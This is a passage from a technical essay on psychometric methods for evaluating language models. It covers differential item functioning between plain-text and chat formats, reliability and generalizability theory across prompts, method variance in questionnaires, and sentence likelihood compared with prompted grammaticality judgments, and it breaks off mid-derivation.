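$$\Delta=-2.35\,\ln\hat\alpha\approx-2.3$$

*Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a page in the manual for the test-analysis program Winsteps, gives ETS's DIF categories in log-odds. An item is in the top category if its DIF is at least 0.64 and significantly greater than 0.43. The item in the example qualifies, with a DIF of 0.98 and a standard error of 0.23.

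The test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose the chat format raised the number of right answers in the low stratum from 20 to 40 and lowered it in the high stratum from 80 to 60. The odds ratios would be 0.375 and 2.67, but the common odds ratio would be exactly 1.

The result also depends on the score that defines the strata. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their overall HarmBench score, 13 of 398 items showed DIF. HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text, and the responses fitted three related abilities better than one. When they matched models separately on each kind of request, only one item still showed DIF. The original 13 may therefore have come from combining different behaviors in one score. But each narrower score has fewer items, including the one being tested, so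 matching on it may also have hidden real differences between the developers.

Matching on total score is safe only under certain conditions. In *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, Zwick (1989) recalls Holland and Thayer's proof for the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. They proved that, with a suitable matching score, an item whose response curve is the same in both groups also satisfies the Mantel–Haenszel condition. When items differ in discrimination, a difference in average ability between the groups can produce false alarms, so the evaluator should expect some if a template lowers scores a great deal.

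### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. For one item, let $s$ be the matching score and let $F$ be 0 in plain text and 1 in chat. The evaluator fits

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1s+\beta_2F+\beta_3sF$$

in three steps: first with the score alone, then with the format added, and then with the format-by-ability term $sF$. If the format improves the fit, the item has DIF. If the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

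For the two invented examples, we code the low stratum as $s=-1$ and the high stratum as $s=1$. In the original table, $\beta_2=-0.98$ and $\beta_3=0$, so chat lowers the log-odds by 0.98 in both strata. In the version that the Mantel–Haenszel test missed, $\beta_2=0$ and $\beta_3=-0.98$, so the slope falls from 1.39 to 0.41 in chat, and the question separates strong models from weak ones much less well.

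*Differential Item Functioning*, a tutorial by Briggs that covers both methods, calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for item bias. For example, a question that depends on following an instruction exactly may become easier for post-trained models when it is presented in the chat template they were trained on. That DIF is a defect if the exam is meant to test chemistry, but the item might be one of the best on an exam meant to test instruction following.

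### Linking difficulties on anchor items

Another approach is to fit an item response model separately in each format and compare the item difficulties. Each fit sets its own zero point, usually the average ability of the models. A general fall in scores would therefore appear as a rise in the difficulty of every item. Anchor items, which the evaluator assumes to be free of DIF, show how much of the rise to remove.

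Suppose that the anchors have an average difficulty of 0 in plain text and 0.4 in chat, and that another item goes from 0.2 to 1.4. Its raw shift is 1.2, but 0.4 of that is common to the anchors, so its anchor-corrected shift $\Delta b$ is 0.8. *DIF detection*, a short comparison of this method with Mantel–Haenszel, gives the test statistic

$$z=\frac{\Delta b}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two difficulties. If both are 0.2, $z$ is 2.8, although this ignores any uncertainty about the anchors.

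Anchors can fail, so testing organizations check them. In *A Mantel-Haenszel Procedure in Test Equating*, Michaelides applied the Mantel–Haenszel statistic to the common items that link two forms of an exam. In another check, called purification, the evaluator starts with all items as anchors, removes those that show DIF, estimates again with the rest, and repeats. This works if most items are stable. If a template made 80% of the questions harder by 0.5, purification would tend to keep those questions as anchors and make the other 20% appear to have become easier.

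### The same models in both formats

The standard Mantel–Haenszel test assumes that the plain-text and chat rows contain different, independent respondents, but a comparison of formats usually has the same models in both rows. A model that answers an item correctly in plain text will probably answer it correctly in chat too, and the test's standard error does not account for this correlation.

Suppose that the 400 answers in the original example came from 200 models that each answered the item once in each format, with 120 right answers in plain text and 80 in chat. If 50 models were right only in plain text and 10 only in chat, McNemar's test, which treats each model as its own stratum, uses just these 60 models. Its chi-square is 25.4, compared with the ordinary test's 18.0. The ordinary test was too cautious here because it counted stable differences between models as noise.

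But matching each model with itself discards the adjustment for ability. If the template lowered every answer by the same amount, McNemar's test could flag every item on the exam. A better solution is a mixed logistic model, which describes all items and both formats together:

$$\log\frac{P_{mjF}}{1-P_{mjF}}=\theta_m+u_mF-b_j-\delta_jF$$

Here $\theta_m$ is model $m$'s ability in plain text, $u_m$ is the change in its ability in chat, and $b_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$. The DIF is $\delta_j$, the item's extra difficulty in chat, which averages zero over the anchors. Using the same $\theta_m$ for both formats accounts for the pairing.

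Related models create the opposite problem by making the standard error too small. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their count of items with DIF. An evaluator can account for it by repeatedly drawing whole families at random with replacement, keeping all of a family's models in both formats, and refitting the equation each time. The spread of the estimates gives the standard error.

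A further precaution is to check whether the same DIF appears in models that were not used to find it. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied DIF between model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma on five benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, keeping all models uploaded by the same account in the same half. The DIF estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Much of the DIF was therefore reproducible, but a list of affected items from one half would have poorly predicted which individual items were affected in the other. Blinded annotation of the questions' content did not explain the pattern.

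### Has the item become harder or the model less able?

The mixed model can't separate a change in ability from a general change in difficulty either, because we can add any constant to all the changes in ability $u_m$ and to all the item shifts $\delta_j$ without altering a single predicted probability. Suppose that an exam has two questions and that chat lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1.0 on question A and 0.2 on question B, for every model. Each of these accounts fits perfectly:

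| Assumption | Change in ability | Added difficulty of A | Added difficulty of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is an anchor | −1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| B is an anchor | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item shifts average zero | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The data show only that A became 0.8 harder relative to B. Whether we conclude that A became harder, B became easier, or both depends on the assumption.

The central problem for PrismEval, a method from the 2026 University of Washington thesis *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, is separating changes in task difficulty from changes in model capability. The thesis treats each combination of prompt features as a group and points out that a prompt, unlike nationality or sex in human testing, can change both at once. PrismEval estimates a main effect for each prompt feature, such as option order, and adds random item effects for how individual tasks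 depart from the general pattern in particular prompts. If these random effects average zero, as they normally do, any shift that all tasks share goes into the main effects. The method can then find unusual tasks, but it can't show whether the shared shift reflects ability or difficulty.

PrismEval's data come from *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), which took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and varied five features of the prompt: the option labels, the separators between options, the order of options, the wording of the instruction, and whether the prompt contained worked examples. Combining all the variants gives more than 6,500 prompts per question. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt.

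The thesis analyzed the responses of five open-weight models to 6,005 of these configurations. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, more so for some models than others. However, only a small set of tasks shifted in difficulty beyond these general effects, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. This is encouraging because general effects are easier to model than thousands of task-specific ones. But DOVE's five features don't include the chat template, and five models are too few to show how item effects vary across models in general.

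Other researchers resolve the ambiguity by assumption. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, assumes that a question has the same difficulty in every language and attributes all remaining differences to the model's ability in that language. If translation did make some questions harder, the added difficulty would appear as lower ability in its estimates.

### DIF in translated benchmarks

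In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for the shift in the items. They gave 102 instruction-tuned models the grade-school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models the general-knowledge questions of Global MMLU in seven. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language in MGSM, and for each combination of language and subject area in Global MMLU. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They then compared each remaining item's difficulty in the other languages with its difficulty in English.

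| Benchmark | Tested items with DIF | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

The shifts are measured in log-odds and include items without significant DIF. Pooled over both benchmarks, they correspond to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

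These figures are partly a product of the method. The percentages exclude the anchors, which were chosen because they were the most stable items. MGSM has 187 tested items and 63 anchors, so if no anchor has DIF, the rate for the whole benchmark drops from 48% to 36%. The average shift ignores the direction of each shift, so estimation errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. With about 100 models, error alone would produce an average of at least 0.2, which is still far below 1.14.

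Dhar and colleagues have a more basic reservation, which is that classical DIF tests match respondents on ability, and ability is "ill-defined" in this setting because the language itself affects a model's overall performance. A model's score in Swahili reflects both its mathematics and its Swahili, so there is no language-independent score to match on. They used anchors to avoid assuming that models are equally able in every language. But an item can keep its rank while its difficulty changes. If translation into Swahili made all 63 anchors harder by the same amount, this would appear in the analysis as a general effect of the language.

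Discrimination was much less stable than difficulty. On MGSM, a coefficient of agreement between languages (1 means identical item rankings) was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. The researchers could not find anchors with stable discriminations, so they tested only for shifts in difficulty. Non-uniform DIF may be just as common, but their tests could not establish this.

### When the response is a probability

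All the tests so far score answers as right or wrong. An evaluator could score a probability readout the same way, by counting an item as right when the correct option's probability exceeds 0.5, but would then miss a fall from 0.95 to 0.55. It is better to keep the probability and replace the logistic regression with one suited to continuous responses.

The simplest method is an ordinary linear regression of the correct option's log-odds on ability, format and their product. In factor analysis terms, uniform DIF is a change in the item's intercept, and non-uniform DIF is a change in its loading. The evaluator should also check whether the residual variance changes between formats. One weakness is that log-odds exaggerate differences near certainty. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 differ by 4.6 in log-odds, more than 0.1 and 0.9 do, though hardly any decision would depend on the difference.

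Models for proportions avoid this. A fractional logistic regression fits the same S-shaped curve to the average probability. Its standard errors need care, because a probability of 0.7 isn't the same kind of evidence as seven right answers in ten attempts. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions Beta-IRT, a recent method that uses token probabilities in an item response model. The paper's own method combines token probabilities with right-or-wrong answers.

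Probabilities can also show DIF that right-or-wrong scores do not. Suppose that a chat template doubles the log-odds of every answer to a set of two-option questions. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.69 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.31, but the more probable option stays the same. A DIF test on right-or-wrong scores would find no change, while one on probabilities could find DIF in nearly every item. The evaluator should therefore estimate one change of scale for the whole format and look for items that depart from it.

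### Testing base against chat format

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested individual benchmark items for DIF between base and chat formats. The closest is *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, only one of them a base model, on 2,399 multiple-choice items. It kept the prompt the same and compared scoring the option's letter with scoring its full text. Its statistical model places language models and items on a map, where a short distance between a model and an item means that the model does better on that item than its overall ability and the item's difficulty would predict.

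Items with the same correct answer lay closer together on the map when the researchers scored letters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect grouping, the grouping increased by 0.06 or 0.09, depending on whether they included one small model. So the scoring method changed which models succeeded on which items, partly according to the answer key. Such patterns can be extreme. In the same paper's leaderboard data, one model got all 122 "Yes" items on a logic task right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and another did the reverse. If a template made models more inclined to say "Yes", about half the items would become easier and half harder, and the average score might not change.

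A direct test of base against chat format would give the same items to the base and post-trained versions of many models, each in plain text and in a chat template. That makes four conditions. With $w=1$ for post-trained weights and $t=1$ for the template, the log-odds of a right answer to item $j$ by a model from pair $m$ would be

$$\theta_{mwt}-(b_j+w\,\delta_j+t\,\tau_j+wt\,\kappa_j)$$

Ability $\theta_{mwt}$ can differ in all four conditions. The template adds $\tau_j$ to the item's difficulty for base models and $\tau_j+\kappa_j$ for post-trained ones. Post-training adds $\delta_j$ in plain text. Comparing just the base model in plain text with the post-trained model in chat would give only the sum $\delta_j+\tau_j+\kappa_j$.

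The evaluator should choose anchors using half of the model families and test the remaining items on the other half, so that the chance variation that made some anchors look stable doesn't also affect the test. Repeating the analysis with several sets of anchors would also help, as would comparing two versions of the plain prompt that differ only in a line break. If nearly as many items are flagged in that comparison as with the chat template, the effect isn't specific to the template. The evaluator should also record the total probability on the permitted answers in each condition, since a low total can be mistaken for DIF.

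With 200 items and a 5% threshold, chance alone would flag about ten. Dhar and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. Stewart and colleagues used a stricter cutoff. They simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and set the cutoff at the value that only 5% of those maximums exceeded.

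Significance should be reported with an effect size, both for the item and for the comparison being made. Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel in a total score, and even small shifts can reorder models whose scores are close. When Zheng and Yang rescored models on the half of each benchmark with the least DIF between families, the overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of the cross-family pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other changed order, compared with 11–25% with random halves. On the fifth, choosing items by DIF made no difference beyond chance.

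The main obstacle is the number of models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.64 in an item that half of the models get right, an unpaired test needs about 150 independent models in each format. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 items, which divides the 5% threshold by 200, it needs about 400. Pairing reduces these numbers, but there are probably too few unrelated families of base and post-trained models to test every item reliably.

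With less data, evaluators could estimate how much the item shifts vary, as PrismEval does with random effects, without identifying the affected items. Or they could test groups of items that a template might affect in the same way, such as those with the same correct answer. Testing a hundred "Yes" items together can reveal a shift too small to detect in any one of them.

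## Prompt variation as measurement error or as a change of test

A DIF test of plain text against chat usually has one plain prompt and one chat prompt. The evaluator could have written either in many other ways, and each change might also have moved the readouts. The evaluator can average over these changes if they only add noise, but if some of them change what the readout measures, the average would mix two different tests.

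### Reliability

Suppose we want to know how difficult each exam question is for a model, and we give the exam with one prompt. Some of the differences between questions would reappear with another prompt, and some would not. Reliability is the share of the variance that would reappear. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the questions' averages over all suitable prompts, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the deviations from those averages under a single prompt. The reliability of one prompt is

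$$\rho_1=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the deviations are independent from prompt to prompt, averaging over $K$ prompts divides $\sigma^2$ by $K$. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) estimated these reliabilities for 15 instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. The highest single-prompt value for any model was 0.65. Averaging over four prompts would raise it to $2.6/2.95=0.88$, and averaging over sixteen to $10.4/10.75=0.97$. When the signal is very weak, though, reliability can stay low even after averaging over many prompts. Two very small models that answered near chance had single-prompt reliabilities of about 0.04, and averaging over 32 prompts brought them only to about 0.55.

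Reliability depends on how the scores are used. Qwen2.5-7B was among the models with a reliability of 0.65, but its total accuracy varied by only 1.1 percentage points across all 32 prompts, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. One prompt is therefore enough to estimate this model's total accuracy, but not to study which questions it gets wrong.

Noise also makes two formats look less alike than they are. Charles Spearman's correction for this divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If question difficulties in plain text and in chat correlate at 0.55, and each format has a reliability of 0.65, the corrected correlation is $0.55/0.65=0.85$. A corrected value well below one suggests that the formats differ by more than noise. But the correction becomes erratic when an estimated reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni applied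 it to two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, and the corrected correlation exceeded one in magnitude in 70 of 100 image classes. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds, which keeps the correction small.

The prompts have to differ in the ways the evaluator wants to generalize over, so rerunning an identical prompt isn't enough. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave the same scores in both runs, which produced a coefficient of 1.000. Any judge that repeated its scores would have got the same coefficient, however poor its judgments.

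### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance among its sources. It calls each feature that varies in a study, such as the question or the wording, a facet. For the score of question $i$ under prompt $v$,

$$Y_{iv}=\mu+\alpha_i+\phi_v+(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how easy question $i$ is, and $\phi_v$ is the shift that prompt $v$ gives to every question. The interaction $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$ contains the shift specific to question $i$ under prompt $v$, which PrismEval estimates as a random item effect. If each combination is run only once, the interaction also contains any remaining noise.

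If we average over $N$ questions and $V$ prompts, the variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2}{NV}$$

The middle term doesn't contain $N$, so adding questions can't reduce it. Suppose that questions contribute a variance of 0.12, the interaction 0.06, and prompts 0.0009, which is a standard deviation of three percentage points. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

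| Questions | Prompts | Actual standard error | Standard error that ignores prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 | – |

The last two designs need the same number of answers, but the one with ten prompts is twice as precise. If an evaluator ignored the variation between prompts, adding questions would make the confidence interval less reliable. A 95% confidence interval would contain the true average 58% of the time with 1,000 questions and only 22% of the time with 10,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same decline in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

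These formulas also explain why published estimates of prompt sensitivity seem to disagree. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated accuracy to prompts, and four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. *perturber* (2026), which introduces a tool for altering prompts, cites Romanou and colleagues' finding that phrasing can account for up to half of a model's performance variance. The share depends on the study's design as well as the model. In the invented example, the same general shift from the prompt makes up 13% of the variance with 30 questions and 83% with 1,000. A spread in percentage points is easier to compare across studies.

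When models are compared, a shift that affects every model equally cancels out, so the main concern is the interaction between model and format. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) computes a ratio to assess this interaction. A value near one means that the score describes a particular pairing of model and instrument, not the model alone. Such estimates need many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) obtained a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 for safety scores across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (programs that manage a model's prompts and steps), but with only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

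A facet is random if its levels are a sample from a larger set we want to generalize to, and fixed if we care about those particular levels. Messing treats questions and wordings as random but the choice of model as fixed. Wordings count as random only if they all measure the same construct, so Messing requires them to share the task, the content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is more permissive. It treats a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates the retrieval of documents as random draws from the strategies people commonly use. That suits a question about how much results depend on the user's strategy, but not a claim about what a model can answer without reasoning, because most of the average would come from the wrong condition.

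### Sixteen reversed rankings

Li and Ni compared 15 models to test what happens when evaluators average over a facet that should be fixed. Each model answered 2,365 ARC-Easy questions under 16 configurations, which combined four instruction wordings with four option orders. Each model did this once zero-shot, with no worked examples, and once two-shot, with the same two solved questions before every item. Eleven of the models also answered selections of the same length from HellaSwag, MMLU and OpenBookQA. Li and Ni used each model's own chat template throughout and took the option letter with the highest next-token score as its answer.

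For every pair of models, they averaged the difference in accuracy over the 16 configurations, separately for zero-shot and two-shot. They put intervals around these gaps that were wide enough to cover all the gaps on a benchmark at once with 95% probability. A model won only if both intervals favored it, which happened in 221 of 270 pairs. In 33 pairs at least one interval included zero. In the other 16, the two settings had opposite winners. Four of the ARC-Easy pairs show the possibilities, with gaps in percentage points:

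| First model minus second | Zero-shot | Two-shot | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2-1.5B | +4.6 | +3.6 | +4.1 | first model wins |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Falcon3-3B | +2.8 | +0.4 | +1.6 | no verdict |
| Qwen2-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B | −3.8 | +16.6 | +6.4 | reversal |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2-0.5B | +6.1 | −6.9 | −0.4 | reversal |

An evaluator who pooled the two settings would report that Qwen2-1.5B beats Llama-3.2-3B by 6.4 points. Adding wordings and questions would make this figure more precise, but it would still describe neither setting. Pooling produced a single winner in 15 of the 16 reversals. The exception was probably the pair in the last row, whose gaps almost cancel.

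The sixteen reversals are not sixteen independent discoveries, because fifteen of them involve Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Easy its accuracy fell from 88.5% zero-shot to 67.7% two-shot, while Qwen2-1.5B stayed between 84% and 85%. Li and Ni then gave Llama the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation, with a user asking each question and the assistant replying with a letter. With the options in their original order, its accuracy under the four wordings was:

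| Llama-3.2-3B | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Two examples inside the question's message | 78.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% | 36.6% |
| Two examples as earlier turns | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.5% |

The examples lowered the model's accuracy only when they were in the same message as the question, and they lowered it far more with one wording than with the others. Two smaller models that had also done worse with inline examples improved on their zero-shot scores when the examples were earlier turns, and Falcon3-3B hardly changed. Li and Ni did not rerun Qwen2-1.5B, but it would have to gain about five points from the new arrangement to match Llama.

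Keeping the settings apart means missing some real differences between models. In simulated benchmarks where the ranking was the same in both settings, Li and Ni's method found the right winner for 89.5% of pairs, while pooling found a winner for almost all. When the true gaps were small, the figures were 4.5% and 33.3%. But in simulations where the ranking reversed, pooling produced a false winner for 64.6% of pairs, so the caution seems worthwhile for claims about which model is better.

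### Replicate or protocol

Li and Ni call a prompt variation a replicate if it isn't named in the reported result and any version could stand in for another. Wording and option order are replicates, and evaluators average over them. A variation that is named in the result, as in "two-shot accuracy", is a protocol, and each protocol gets its own score. Evaluators should decide which variations are replicates before the analysis, so that they can't choose the grouping that gives the most convenient answer. When in doubt, they should treat the variation as a protocol, because wrongly merging two settings can produce a false winner, while separating them unnecessarily only reduces statistical power.

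This rule's weakness is that it relies on names. "Two-shot accuracy" doesn't specify whether the examples were in the same message as the question or in earlier turns, yet for Llama under the fourth wording that choice made a 53-point difference. Evaluators who consider only what the usual label mentions will miss such choices.

Treating two prompts as exchangeable requires evidence about their scores as well as their meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) checks meaning carefully. An LLM judge assesses samples of every kind of altered prompt, and three experts label samples of the alterations most likely to change the meaning, such as typos and deleted words. But examples placed inline and examples placed in earlier turns contain the same questions and answers, so they would pass any check of meaning even if their scores differed. Evaluators can collect evidence about scores without abandoning the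 rule by deciding the grouping in advance and then publishing the score for every wording, which would have revealed the 36.6%.

The choice between a chat template and plain text fits Li and Ni's description of a protocol much better than their description of a replicate, though their data can't settle the question because they never removed the template. Evaluators compare these two specific formats rather than sampling from a larger set of equivalent ones. The formats also aren't interchangeable, since a post-trained model has learned to answer inside its template and a base model usually has not. Averaging accuracy across the two would give the accuracy of a model that people use in plain text half the time, which evaluators rarely need to know.

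Averaging across formats is defensible if the construct is knowledge that a model can express in any format. Even then, two formats give a very poor estimate of how much formats vary, and the evaluator would first have to show that plain text and chat agree apart from noise. It is safer to use the same wordings and option orders in both formats, average over them within each format, and compare the two averages. The evaluator can treat small choices within a template, such as an extra line break, as replicates if they turn out to matter little.

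### Sensitivity due to scoring

Much of the concern about prompts goes back to 2023, when Sclar and colleagues found that formatting choices alone, such as spacing and capitalization, could change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Messing still cites this figure. The models of that time are now obsolete, and later researchers have questioned how much of the sensitivity came from the models themselves.

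Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, they scored four open models by the log-likelihoods of the options, and also had an LLM judge compare written answers with the correct ones. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the four models' rankings under different templates was 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

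This is good evidence that many models write much the same answers whatever the template. It is less reassuring for anyone who measures with probability readouts, because those were the unstable scores, and finding a steadier scoring method doesn't make them more stable. The improvement also varied by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

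Human annotators checked samples of the written answers. Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Its overall accuracy varied little on either benchmark, even though, as with Qwen2.5-7B, it got many individual questions right under some templates and wrong under others.

Written answers can also be marked wrongly when the scorer doesn't fit the format of the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge but scored the first character of the reply. Average accuracy was 14%, compared with 80% for the other prompts, because replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". Accuracy rose to 76% when they searched the same replies for a final answer, and to 81% when they had each model add one letter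 after its reasoning.

Large differences remained among the prompts without an instruction to reason. On SST-2, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, Mistral-7B's best and worst accuracies were 50 points apart, compared with 8 for the smaller Phi-4-mini. Across ten models, size did not reliably predict this spread on any of the five benchmarks. Scoring may still account for some of the remaining differences. The largest spread, 92 points, was for a model trained to reason before answering, and a scorer that reads the first character seems poorly suited to such a model.

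Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. They used a regression to estimate how much of the variation in the model's raw next-token scores came from the template and how much from the question. The template explained more than the question did in nine of 11 small, mostly older models. But the softmax ignores any constant added to all the raw scores, so a template that raised the scores of A, B, C and D by five each would add a lot of variation to this analysis without changing any option's probability. The result therefore doesn't establish that templates matter more than questions for rescaled readouts.

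### Stable scores that measure the instrument

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything the prompts have in common as signal. If every prompt pushes a model toward the same end of a scale, averaging doesn't remove the push, and it makes the scores look more reliable. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for variation that comes from how something is measured, and it is hardest to detect when all the measurements share it.

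*The Unsampled Truth* measures how much of this variation appears when researchers deliberately change the method. It gave 13 instruction-tuned models the 44 items of a Big Five questionnaire, with one of five personas in the prompt. For each persona and item, it created 625 prompts by combining five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the item's wording and the answer symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). It used the option probabilities to compute the distance between two answer distributions, where moving all the probability from 3 to 4 counts as one point. The answer distributions for two prompts with the same persona and item differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model.

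In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item or persona did. The study then compared the variation explained by the personas, which were meant to affect the answers, with that explained by the four irrelevant features. For many items, the irrelevant features accounted for more than half of the total, even in models with 14 billion parameters.

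That threshold is easier to pass than it sounds because it compares four irrelevant features with one relevant one. If all five explained equal amounts, the irrelevant share would be 80%. The personas may also have contained too little about personality to produce different answers. The ranking of the irrelevant features is more reliable, and it matters for the choice of replicates. The study treats the answer symbols as interchangeable, but Messing requires a constant answer format, which would arguably make each set of symbols a separate protocol.

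Averaging over the 625 prompts would remove much of the disagreement between them, but not a tendency they share, such as a preference for one end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues traced most of the variation between models to this preference and found that it can produce excellent reliability statistics. They gave the models 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks with different proportions of reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when few or no items were reversed, but when about half were, the average correlation between items was close to zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52.

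Their equation shows how this happens. Suppose that the trait contributes a variance of 0.15, the preference for one end contributes 0.85, and each item adds independent noise with a variance of 1. For a scale of ten items, this gives:

| Items | Cronbach's alpha | Share of score variance due to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| All worded in the same direction | 0.91 | 14% |
| Half reversed | 0.22 | 60% |

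The scale with the higher alpha is a much worse measure of the trait. Reversing half the items cancels the preference in the total score, but it also lowers alpha by making the items less consistent with one another.

Changing the readout did not solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten conditions, varying whether they took answers from probabilities or from generated text, whether earlier items stayed in the prompt, and whether the answer scale was flipped. The correlation between the proportion of reversed items and the items' average agreement was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, compared with −0.41 in people.

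The study covered only post-trained models, so we don't know whether base models have the same preference or whether a chat template changes it. If a template moved a model half a point toward "agree" on every item, the model would appear half a point more neurotic on a neuroticism scale with no reversed items, half a point less neurotic on one with only reversed items, and no different on a balanced one.

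## Sentence likelihood compared with prompted judgment

Rewording a question can't expose a bias that every version shares, but a different kind of measurement might. Psychologists treat matching results from two dissimilar methods as convergent evidence that both measure the same construct. An anxiety questionnaire, for instance, is more credible if people's scores match how anxious their friends rate them.

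Grammar is a good place to look for such evidence because we can measure what a model has learned about it in two very different ways. Sentence likelihood is the probability the model assigns to a sentence when we ask no question. For a prompted judgment, we ask the model about the sentence and read the probability of its answer. If both measures reflect the same knowledge, they should succeed and fail on largely the same sentences.

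### Minimal pairs

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical, but also because it is long, contains rare words, or describes something people seldom mention. Linguists therefore compare likelihoods within minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs, covers 67 grammatical patterns.

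Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal justification. They treat a sentence as a message that someone has expressed either correctly or with an error. Let $P(m)$ be the probability of the message, $\epsilon$ the chance of an error, and $K$ the number of different errors that someone could make. If both sentences in a pair express the same message and the second contains one error, their assumptions give

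$$P(s_{\text{good}})\approx(1-\epsilon)\,P(m),\qquad P(s_{\text{bad}})\approx\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,P(m)$$

The difference in log-probability is then $\log(K/\epsilon)$, which doesn't depend on the message. With an error rate of 1% and 100 possible errors, it is 9.2.

If the messages differ, their probabilities no longer cancel, and a message 10,000 times as probable would offset the grammatical sentence's whole advantage. "He went to the store herself" can therefore be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself". Some critics have argued that if likelihood reflected grammaticality, a single cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues predicted that no cutoff would separate unpaired sentences well, because their messages vary so much, and confirmed this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

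Each pair gives two margins that we can compare. The likelihood margin is

$$\Delta_L=\log P(s_{\text{good}})-\log P(s_{\text{bad}})$$

For the judgment margin, we can show the model both sentences and ask whether 1 or 2 is better. We ask twice, with the good sentence first in prompt $x_1$ and second in prompt $x_2$, and average:

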